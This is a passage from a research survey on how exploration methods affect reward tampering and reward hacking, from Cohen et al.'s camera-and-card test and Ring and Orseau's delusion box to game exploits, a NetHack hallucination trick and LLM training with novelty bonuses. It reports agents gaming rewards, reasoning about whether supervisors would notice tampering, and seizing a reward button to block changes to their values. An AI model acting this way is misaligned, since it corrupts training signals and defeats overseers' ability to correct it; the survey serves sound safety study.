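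Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that it will never give a reward. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never takes action 1 again. If action 1 were a reward switch that someone connected at step 101, the agent would never discover that it worked.

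### Why real agents may not find the button

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that guarantees of optimal behaviour have little bearing on the agents people actually train. His argument about exploration runs as follows:

1. Convergence theorems guarantee that an agent will learn the behaviour with the highest reward only if it explores thoroughly enough.
2. An agent that tried every action in the real world would quickly destroy itself, so real agents will not explore like this.
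3. The theorems therefore do not imply that a real agent will learn wireheading, which means taking direct control of its own reward.

Turner illustrates this with an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that calculated the value of every state would eventually send the agent to get the drug. But a person who never tries the drug doesn't acquire the habit, however rewarding the drug would have been.

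The claim that trying everything is fatal agrees with the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. But an agent can avoid fatal actions, leave most others untried, and still discover one particular button if pressing it is harmless and easy. Turner's argument refutes the claim that wireheading is inevitable, but the probability of wireheading still depends on how the agent explores and where the button is.

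Turner's other argument applies even if the agent knows what triggers its reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these probably concern trash and bins. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the reward, training has not strengthened any tendency to seek reward itself, so the robot has no reason to press the button. Turner makes this argument for algorithms such as PPO, which do not use a model of the environment.

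Turner argues that even though training selects for high reward, an agent may not learn to seek reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The data do not determine which of these the agent will pursue when they require different actions.

Turner concedes that if an agent pressed the button while exploring early in training, it would become more likely to press it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. The exploration method therefore matters, because a directed explorer might reach the button before it had learned any stable aims.

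Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, revises part of the argument. In 2022, he assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models learn to predict large amounts of text during pretraining, so they can know what reward is, and that people expect AI systems to seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task.

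Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as just one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent's aims

In the discussion below Turner's essay, Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes how an agent might deliberately avoid exploring its reward channel. At first, reward and task completion nearly always occur together, so the agent may come to want either or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and understands its own training, it can predict that tampering would bring a large reward and that this reward would make it care less about the task. It therefore has a reason to stay away from the reward channel.

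Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids cocaine because they do not want to become addicted. A capable agent would need similar foresight anyway to avoid testing what happens when it drops an anvil on its own head.

Turner gives a similar example. Training has taught an agent to collect raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each. A maze contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent predicts that getting the blueberry would teach it to seek blueberries instead, it can reduce its chance of exploring the maze to zero. The commenter jacob_cannell objects that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible agent that plans with a model would get the blueberry.

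The disagreement depends on how the agent compares plans. An agent that ranks them by predicted reward goes for the blueberry, while one that ranks them by how well they serve the aims it has already learned may avoid the maze. R-max and UCRL2 rank plans by predicted reward and are optimistic about whatever is unknown, so neither can protect an existing aim in the way Byrnes describes.

An epsilon-greedy agent can't override its own random actions, but it can avoid places where one might press the button. A learned novelty bonus works against this avoidance because it reinforces the agent's tendency to approach unfamiliar places. Avoidance is therefore most plausible when the agent's learned aims control its exploration and no separate rule or bonus pushes it towards the unknown.

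An agent that avoided exploring its reward channel would also keep any mistaken aims it had. Byrnes does not offer avoidance as a safety proposal, and worries that agents might lock in their values before they had the ones their designers intended. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner contributed to the essay, adds that an agent might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. An agent could therefore interfere with its reward channel even if it did not want reward.

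### Small gaps between reward and task

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that incomplete exploration could lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward. He argues that this would require the reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. An agent that understands the world well tends to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Christiano therefore usually expects training to favour reward-seeking over time.

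Lukas Finnveden applies a similar point to Byrnes's mechanism. He finds deliberate avoidance plausible if reward and task nearly always agree and differ sharply only in rare situations, such as when an AI could seize control of its reward. He finds it less plausible if they always differ slightly. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings may almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action the rater will prefer.

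Suppose raters prefer the less accurate of two answers on 2 percent of questions. An agent that predicts the ratings gets more reward on those questions than an agent that aims for accuracy. To keep training from favouring rating prediction, the accurate agent would have to recognise and avoid those questions, but its designers choose which questions it gets.

Byrnes agrees that small differences favour reward-seeking if everything else is equal, but notes that it may not be. Regularisation, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, could favour an agent that aims at the task even if that agent earns slightly less reward. The outcome depends on the details of the algorithm.

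Finnveden's example also describes an agent that learns to seek high ratings without ever touching the reward channel. If this tendency generalised into a desire for reward itself, the agent would have a reason to look for ways to tamper with the channel, even without an exploration bonus. None of the commenters measures how often training produces such a change.

### Testing what the reward depends on

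*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that plans in an unknown environment and must learn its goal from data. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which accurately reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

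The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number that the camera reads. Every observation fits both explanations until something comes between the box and the camera. Better information about the world would not help the agent tell the two explanations apart, because the box is already perfectly accurate.

The agent can settle the question by holding a card with the number 1 in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, the reward depends on the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to run such a test and then to act on the result, given the following assumptions:

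1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the goal its designers intended.
4. A test that distinguishes the two explanations costs little, whichever is correct.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough choice of actions.
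6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The agent needs no exploration bonus to run the test. Suppose the box always displays 0.6 and γ is 0.99. Carrying on as before gives a discounted total reward of 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. If the reward depends on the camera, holding up the card gives a reward of 1 on every step from now on, for a discounted total of 100. If it depends on the box, suppose the agent loses one step's reward by running the test, which leaves 59.4. The test is then worthwhile if the agent thinks there is more than about a 1.5 percent chance that its reward depends on the camera.

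Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on how much reward the agent risks losing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that someone notices the card and switches the agent off after that step. The test is then worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is at least about an 18 percent chance that its reward depends on the camera. Supervision can therefore make the test unattractive, but only if the agent believes the supervisors will notice and respond.

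A strong initial bias towards the intended goal would also prevent the test, though designers would need a reliable way to create that bias. A narrow choice of actions can make tampering impossible, as with a chess program that can only output legal moves.

Turner questions whether trained agents are the kind that the argument describes. A robot that has simply learned to put trash in bins may never compare explanations of its reward, and so may have no reason to run the test. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because it maximises reward by definition, but he does not expect trained networks to resemble AIXI. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is therefore strongest for agents that explicitly plan to maximise predicted reward, and weaker for agents that act on learned habits.

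In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. For this conclusion to hold, the agent must be able to defeat human attempts to stop it, as well as run a test with a card, which is why the list includes assumptions about what it can achieve and whom it can beat.

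### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which kinds of idealised agents would tamper with their own observations. Everything the agent observes passes through a delusion box, which initially leaves observations unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can replace the real observation with any other.

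| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to set its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of observing that it has reached its goal, preferably soon | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
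| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments its observations rule out | Not consistently |

The agent is not certain at first that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it acts normally instead of using the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Acting normally is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward with no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 71 percent.

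This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes the worst case for using the box. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Their result therefore applies to agents that already know of a route to their reward channel. It doesn't show how soon different exploration methods would find one.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the word "wireheading" to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. He considers the delusion box precisely analogous to wireheading for reinforcement learning agents, because the agent's action raises the reward it observes. The analogy is looser for agents that have no reward signal.

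The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program that produces the box's observations, so it can't learn anything from them about the world behind the box. Using the box also hides the real observations. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

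An agent with no task reward may therefore still investigate a reward channel but has no lasting reason to control it. Orseau (2011) proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for some ways of weighting the future. Such an agent could still do harm while investigating, because nothing in its goal makes it avoid damage.

Most curious agents in practice differ from this ideal. An agent trained on an RND bonus, for example, learns from a number that a program computes, so it is a reinforcement learning agent whose reward measures novelty. It could use a delusion box to show itself an endless series of new pictures, as with the noisy television. If it could alter the memory that holds the bonus, it could also set the number directly. The bonus therefore remains a target for tampering even after the task reward is removed.

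Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the environment can replace the agent with a program that always takes the same action and receives no reward. An optimal reinforcement learning agent can use the box to get the maximum reward while its code remains intact, so it can lose reward only if its code changes. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it considers an action likely enough to delete its code, it never tries that action again, even if the action has become harmless.

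## What experiments in games and gridworlds show

Game studios train novelty-seeking agents to find flaws that designers missed, such as a wall that players can walk through or a trick that always beats the computer. These tests are the closest large-scale evidence on whether directed exploration finds unintended ways to get reward. A few smaller experiments go further by letting the agent obtain a false reward.

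### Searching a map for holes

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a virtual landscape 500 metres square, with climbable walls, lifts and long sequences of jumps. They planted bugs in it, including a missing collision box (the invisible shape that makes a wall solid). They then trained 320 agents with PPO, and the only reward was a count bonus. The program divided the space into points about 5 metres apart, and the N-th visit to a point earned

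0.5 · (1 − N/500)

The hundredth visit was therefore worth 0.4 and the five-hundredth nothing.

In about 24 hours the agents covered 90 percent of an estimated 25,000 reachable points. They also left the map in several places. One route went through the gap left by the missing collision box, but others used faults that nobody had planted. In an early version of the map, agents got stuck between two objects and the physics engine threw them into the sky. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb to a platform that the designers meant players to reach by lift. Crossing the outer boundary ended an episode, so these escapes were by-products of the search for new positions.

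Agents that acted at random reached only the easily accessible areas. Even with more simulated time, they failed on climbs that need several jumps in a row. Like the trained agents, they had the advantage of starting each one-minute episode at a place the search had already reached. Rarely visited places were more likely starting points, much as in Go-Explore.

But the random agents never learned anything, so some of the difference must come from the trained agents' growing skill at jumping and climbing. An epsilon-greedy agent could also acquire that skill if its task rewarded those moves. The bonus also depended only on position, so an agent would have earned nothing extra for pressing a switch without moving.

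### Shortcuts near the intended route

In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) used a map of about the same size but gave their agents four goal areas that were hard to reach. An agent earned 10 points for every step it spent in the active area. The researchers recorded six demonstrations of the intended route to each area. They also inserted bugs by hand.

The agent's reward had three parts:

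α · curiosity + (1 − α) · imitation + goal reward

The curiosity part was an RND bonus, and the imitation part was higher the more the agent's behaviour resembled the demonstrations. In the full method, the program drew a new α between 0 and 1 for each episode and gave the agent its value, so the agent learned to follow the demonstrations closely when α was low and to stray from them when it was high. The researchers compared this method with three fixed values of α.

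| Method | States visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and imitation, α varies | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and imitation, α = 0.5 | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation alone, α = 0 | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity alone, α = 1 | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Agents driven by curiosity alone visited a quarter more states than agents trained with the full method but found three fewer bugs. The bugs Sestini and colleagues illustrate are all shortcuts to a goal area, and an agent that explores close to a known route spends more time where such shortcuts are. In one case, the agent learned to jump over a wall, using a glitch that allowed endless jumps, instead of taking the entrance.

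This suggests that, for reward tampering, where an agent explores matters more than how much it explores. An agent that already knows how to earn reward and tries variations on what works may find a shortcut to the reward sooner than one that explores everywhere. The evidence is thin, though, because the table gives only one count per method and doesn't show how much the results varied across runs.

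It also lacks the comparison that matters most here, with an agent that had only the goal reward and some random actions. Every version used curiosity, imitation or both, so we don't know what such an agent would have found. Sestini and colleagues expected it to have very little chance of ever reaching a goal.

### Withholding reward for known strategies

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the commercial ice hockey game *NHL 26*. The agent earned reward for goals, and smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for promising shots.

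First they trained it 20 times from different random starting points. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. After 20 runs without a third strategy, the chance that another run would produce one could be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence) or much lower, so a tester relying on repetition might wait a long time to see one.

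The researchers then trained agents in sequence. After each run, the program recorded the agent's most common type of shot and its average position over 100 goals. Later agents earned no reward for using the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. A sequence of ten runs produced ten different strategies, including the original two. In a sequence of 30 runs, 19 produced a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, though only three of the last eleven did. When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

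The novelty rule operated only between runs, so this result is weaker evidence for novelty-seeking than it appears. Within a run, every agent explored using Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that adds a reward for keeping the agent's own actions random. That reward ignores what the agent has already tried, so the exploration is undirected. The agent could already reach the extra strategies this way, but the ordinary runs missed them because each settled on whichever of two good strategies it learned first.

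The result is therefore better evidence of what hides an exploit than of which exploration rule finds it. A known source of reward kept the agents away from the alternatives, much as the task reward slows the epsilon-greedy agent on the side path. A trained agent's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that no exploit was available. Even the two sequences produced different sets of strategies, and Fuchs and colleagues warn that an exploit's absence from a second sequence does not prove that a repair worked.

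The novelty rule also had loopholes. Some agents learned to score without shooting. The program at first recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it did not exclude this one. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle, so later agents could still earn reward for repeating them.

### Exploits that needed no novelty bonus

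Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also exploit flaws in games. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated yard, with one team rewarded for hiding and the other for finding them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, using a quirk in how the simulator applied forces. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

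In another account, agents that were supposed to fight small battles in *StarCraft II* left the area where the training program controlled them. The game's own computer player then took over and fought well, so the reward went up.

Competition may explain part of the hide-and-seek result. Each time one team improved, the other team's old strategy stopped earning reward, which has roughly the same effect as the exclusion rule in the hockey experiment. In other cases, the reward itself leads to the exploit in small steps. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator, and their scoring rule gave some credit for any output signal, even noise. The algorithm produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

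Dharna and colleagues chose their accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often each kind of exploration leads to an exploit. It does show that agents can find exploits without a novelty bonus.

A novelty bonus can also lead an agent to break the software it runs in. In Burda and colleagues' study of 54 environments, two curiosity-driven *Pong* players learned to produce rallies so long that the program malfunctioned, which ruined their play. Curiosity took the program into conditions its developers had not foreseen, but nothing in the run suggests that the agents sought the fault or could use it.

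### The agent that hallucinated its goal

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) compares several exploration bonuses on a task whose reward an agent could obtain by deception. The agents were trained to play *NetHack*, which is set in a large dungeon that changes with each game. In the hardest task, an agent received 50 points for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives at least five levels down.

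Their method trained an intrinsic reward function on a language model's judgments. The researchers showed the model pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which suggested better play. For each message, the agent received the reward divided by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared so far in that game, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first.

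With this bonus and the task reward, the agent completed the task in about 30 percent of games (Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent), but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster appeared as the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as completing the task.

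This is closer to reward tampering than any of the game-testing results. The agent changed the reward program's input, which Leike and colleagues count as tampering, but it did so through an ordinary rule of the game and did not change the program itself.

Agents trained with the same base algorithm on the task reward alone made no meaningful progress, either honestly or through the trick. Neither did agents trained with RND or two later novelty bonuses, E3B and NovelD, even after the researchers tuned the size of each bonus. A novelty bonus was therefore not enough for agents to find the trick. The successful bonus drew on a language model's knowledge of what progress in the game looks like, and agents trained with it lived longer and fought better. Since the trick requires surviving thousands of turns, those skills may have mattered as much as any extra exploration.

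The direction of the search also mattered. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model with little change in meaning, the new agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. With the original instructions, the agent could still complete the task under a stricter check that rejected success during hallucination, though less often.

All these agents used PPO, so the experiment does not include epsilon-greedy exploration. It supports the narrower claim that a bonus which helps an agent reach distant rewards can also help it reach a distant exploit.

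### Gridworlds with a false reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, epsilon-greedy Q-learning settled on a false reward in a gridworld of 25 squares. Goal squares give a reward of 0.9, and empty squares give 0.1. On the corrupt square, the agent observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps.

| Agent | How it explores | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
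|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning | Softmax | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising agent (three settings) | Random walk until it has visited every square | 0.915 to 0.926 | 0.666 to 0.765 |

Softmax made the agent wander more than epsilon-greedy did, which lowered its observed reward but let it collect a little true reward. The quantilising agent's true reward implies that it picked a goal square in about 74 to 85 percent of runs, if it stayed on the square it picked.

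The grid was so small that an agent exploring at random had ample time to reach the corrupt square in a million steps. Directed exploration might have got it there sooner, but would have had little effect on where a reward-maximising agent ended up. The experiment tests what an agent does after it finds a false reward.

A second example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* shows that when most actions lead to a false reward, an agent can find it by acting at random, without a sophisticated exploration rule. The agent has ten actions in each of two states. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and the other nine lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 chooses the honest state on 1 percent of steps, and an agent that acted entirely at random would choose it on only 10 percent.

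*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a garden in which an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. If the agent steps onto a square with a bucket, all the tomatoes appear watered, even the dry ones. The researchers trained two standard algorithms. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, explored by occasionally acting at random, while A2C drew its actions from the probabilities it had learned. Neither had a novelty bonus, but both learned to use the bucket, which was only a short distance away, like the false reward in the corrupted gridworld.

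In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world receives feedback through blocks on the floor and can change that feedback by pushing the blocks. Standard agents learned to do so. The experiments mainly compared ways of giving feedback, including a remedy called decoupled approval, so the results do not show how much the exploration rule contributed.

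### What a direct comparison would require

The game tests support the claim that agents that seek novelty reach places random agents do not, including some that designers meant to close off. Inferring that such agents would also reach their reward channel requires more caution, because an agent that climbs out of a map leaves the program that calculates its reward untouched. In both map experiments, the researchers had also planted many of the faults where an agent could reach them, whereas designers would try to keep a reward channel out of reach. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists representative automated testing among the less established uses of AI in games.

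None of these experiments trains the same learning algorithm with epsilon-greedy exploration and with a novelty bonus, then measures how soon each agent tampers with its reward. Gordillo's team compared trained curious agents with untrained random ones. The corrupted gridworld included epsilon-greedy exploration but no agent with a novelty bonus, and the *NetHack* experiment included novelty bonuses but no epsilon-greedy agent.

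The side path from the earlier calculation would make a suitable test. Every agent would use the same learning algorithm, task and number of steps, and only the exploration rule would differ. The path's length would have to be chosen carefully, because all the agents will find a switch one step away, while epsilon-greedy agents will almost certainly never find one ten steps away. The table shows the model's predictions for a million attempts, with ε = 0.1 and four actions in each state.

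| Correct actions needed | Epsilon-greedy: chance of pressing the switch within a million attempts | Directed, m = 100: most attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost certain | 800 |
| 3 | almost certain | 1,200 |
| 4 | 32 percent | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1 percent | 2,000 |

With 100 runs at each length, a difference this large would be obvious at four or five steps. At two or three steps, both kinds of agent should succeed, so the researchers would have to compare the time of the first press.

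A second path, identical except that its switch does nothing, would serve as a control. If directed agents pressed both switches equally often, they would just be exploring thoroughly. If they increasingly preferred the working switch, that would show they had learned from the reward. The experiment should also record the first press separately from when pressing becomes the agent's usual behaviour.

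Two further tests could disprove the general claim. In the first, the optimistic agent would assume a maximum reward no higher than the task reward. The model predicts that an epsilon-greedy agent would then find a distant switch more often than the optimistic agent, given a long enough run. In the second, agents with a learned novelty bonus would face a path on which every state looks like the start, and their advantage should disappear. If directed agents still found the switch first in both tests, optimism and visible novelty would not fully explain their advantage.

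## Exploration and reward hacking in language-model training

The agents in most of these experiments started with no knowledge of their environment, so they had to stumble on an exploit before they could learn to use it. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on text, some of which describes how people cheat on tests and fool automatic checks. The model may try an unintended way to get reward because its pretraining text described it, even without a novelty bonus or random actions.

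### Sampling what pretraining made likely

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. This sampling is undirected, like softmax exploration, because it does not account for what the model has tried before. But pretraining has made some sequences far more likely than others.

Suppose a 20-token line of code would fool the program that grades a programming exercise. A model that picked uniformly from 50,000 tokens would write that line about once in 10^94 attempts. A pretrained model might start the line with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then get each of the other 19 tokens right 90 percent of the time, because the beginning suggests the rest. It would write the line about once in 7,400 attempts, or about twice in a training run that sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 exercises. The length of the side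 path protected the switch because the agent had to find each correct step by chance, independently of the others. Length protects the grader much less, because pretraining makes each correct token likely once the model has written the ones before it.

How strongly training reinforces a trick depends on the algorithm. A common one, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each question, say 16. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 answers get a reward of 0, the model learns nothing from the question. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that such algorithms make no progress when the starting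 model almost never produces a rewarded answer. If one answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its score is about 3.9. If half the answers get a reward of 1, each of those has a score of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on questions that the model can't solve honestly.

The simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show a rich-get-richer effect, in which discovering a high-reward action steers later learning towards it. When two ways of completing a task earn equal reward, training may similarly exaggerate whichever one the model already favoured.

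Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) shows that telling a model about reward hacks can reduce its need to discover them through exploration. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or instructions. They then trained it on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to those methods, and it learned to cheat. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover the same hacks unaided.

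### Finding a behaviour and selecting it

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population, to a model's behaviour during training. One term in the equation is the covariance between the trait and reward. If a share p of answers have the trait, and those answers earn Δ more reward on average than the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)Δ.

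With Δ = 0.4, the covariance is 0.1 when half the answers have the trait, 0.004 when one in a hundred has it, and zero when none does. A rare hack therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and one that never appears can't spread. *Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a small artificial policy. It kept the reward function fixed and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how closely it correlated with the quality of an action. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated ones became rarer.

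Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In the covariance, variety changes Δ, the trait's average reward advantage, while exploration changes p, how often the trait appears. A trick that earns an extra 0.4 in one environment out of ten has an average advantage of 0.04. A general habit of working out what the grader wants might earn the extra 0.4 in all ten.

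A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Variety can make up for a very low starting probability, but not for a probability of zero. A probability of zero is less likely after pretraining, which, as Turner noted in 2025, can teach a model what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

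### Bonuses for new answers

Researchers have added exploration bonuses to language-model training mainly because ordinary training narrows what a model produces. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics questions and counted how many questions each had solved at least once. The trained models were ahead at first, but eventually had solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained models had with the same number of samples. As a model concentrated on the right answers to questions it had solved, it also gave fewer different answers to questions it hadn't solved.

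The first remedy is a count bonus, which adds 1/√N to the correctness reward for an answer that the model has given N times to a question. Counting is practical because the untrained models gave fewer than 50 different final answers to a question on average, even though they could word the reasoning in countless ways.

This bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but it didn't consistently raise test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus sends the model back to answers it already knows to be wrong. Grading is deterministic, so one trial settles whether an answer is right, but a wrong answer given 25 times still earns a bonus of 0.2. Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version, and another that penalises repetition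 within a batch, beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every test measure.

The count bonus can also be hacked, because a model could reason as before and write a different number at the end each time. Song and colleagues guard against this "bonus hacking" by using the bonus to train only the reasoning tokens, not those of the final answer.

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty inside the network instead. They average the activations of the model's last layer over an answer and compress the result into a list of 512 numbers, h. The reward for an answer becomes

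r + β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β sets the weight of the bonus. The matrix Σ is the sum of h hᵀ over the whole group of answers, plus a small constant λ along its diagonal. The bonus is large when few other answers in the group point in the same direction as h. For example, let h have only two numbers and let λ be 1. If seven of eight answers have h = (1, 0) and the eighth has h = (0, 1), each of the seven earns a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth earns 1/2. Because the program builds Σ afresh for each group, this bonus doesn't fade with experience as a count bonus does.

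Tuyls and colleagues evaluate the bonus by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 answers as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. The bonus also removed the loss of pass@k at large k that such training usually causes. But up to k = 64, a rival method that gives extra weight to unlikely correct answers did slightly better on AIME.

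The same measure of novelty can pick a varied selection from a large pool of answers before anyone checks them. For one model, this improved efficiency, measured by how many answers needed checking, by more than 50 percent on four sets of tasks. The method doesn't save computing time, because the model still has to write the whole pool.

Other methods use older ideas. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for random-looking output, for answers with a new meaning, and for curiosity. The curiosity bonus is computed by random network distillation, as in the Atari experiments. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers the hidden-state bonus as an option for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. The risk of reward hacking is greater there because the grader may misjudge unusual answers.

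Pass@k can't show whether a bonus encourages hacking. It counts any answer the checker accepts as correct, so an answer that exploited a flaw in the checker would raise the score. A direct test would use tasks whose checker has a known flaw and compare how often the model exploits it when β = 0 and when β > 0.

Suppose honest answers earn 0.8 on average, a hack earns 1, and the network represents the two as (1, 0) and (0, 1). When one answer in eight is a hack, the bonus increases the hack's lead from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.375β. When seven in eight are hacks, the bonus favours the single honest answer, which scores higher than the hacks if β is more than about 0.53. The formula therefore suggests that a novelty bonus can help a rare hack become established and later keep it from taking over completely. Tuyls and colleagues also found that training with the bonus led to answers that were much less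 likely under the original model, and a hack that pretraining made rare would be among such answers.

### Optimism about a learned reward model

For many tasks, such as giving advice, no program can check the answer. Developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Optimism here means favouring answers that the reward model might score too low because its training data contained few like them.

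*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a confidence bound to set an exploration bonus. The bonus closely resembles that of Tuyls and colleagues, but applies to pairs of answers and depends on all comparisons collected so far. Two methods from 2024, exploratory preference optimisation and value-incentivised preference optimisation, build optimism into the training objective instead. When no new labels will arrive, value-incentivised preference optimisation can be made pessimistic by reversing the sign of its optimistic term.

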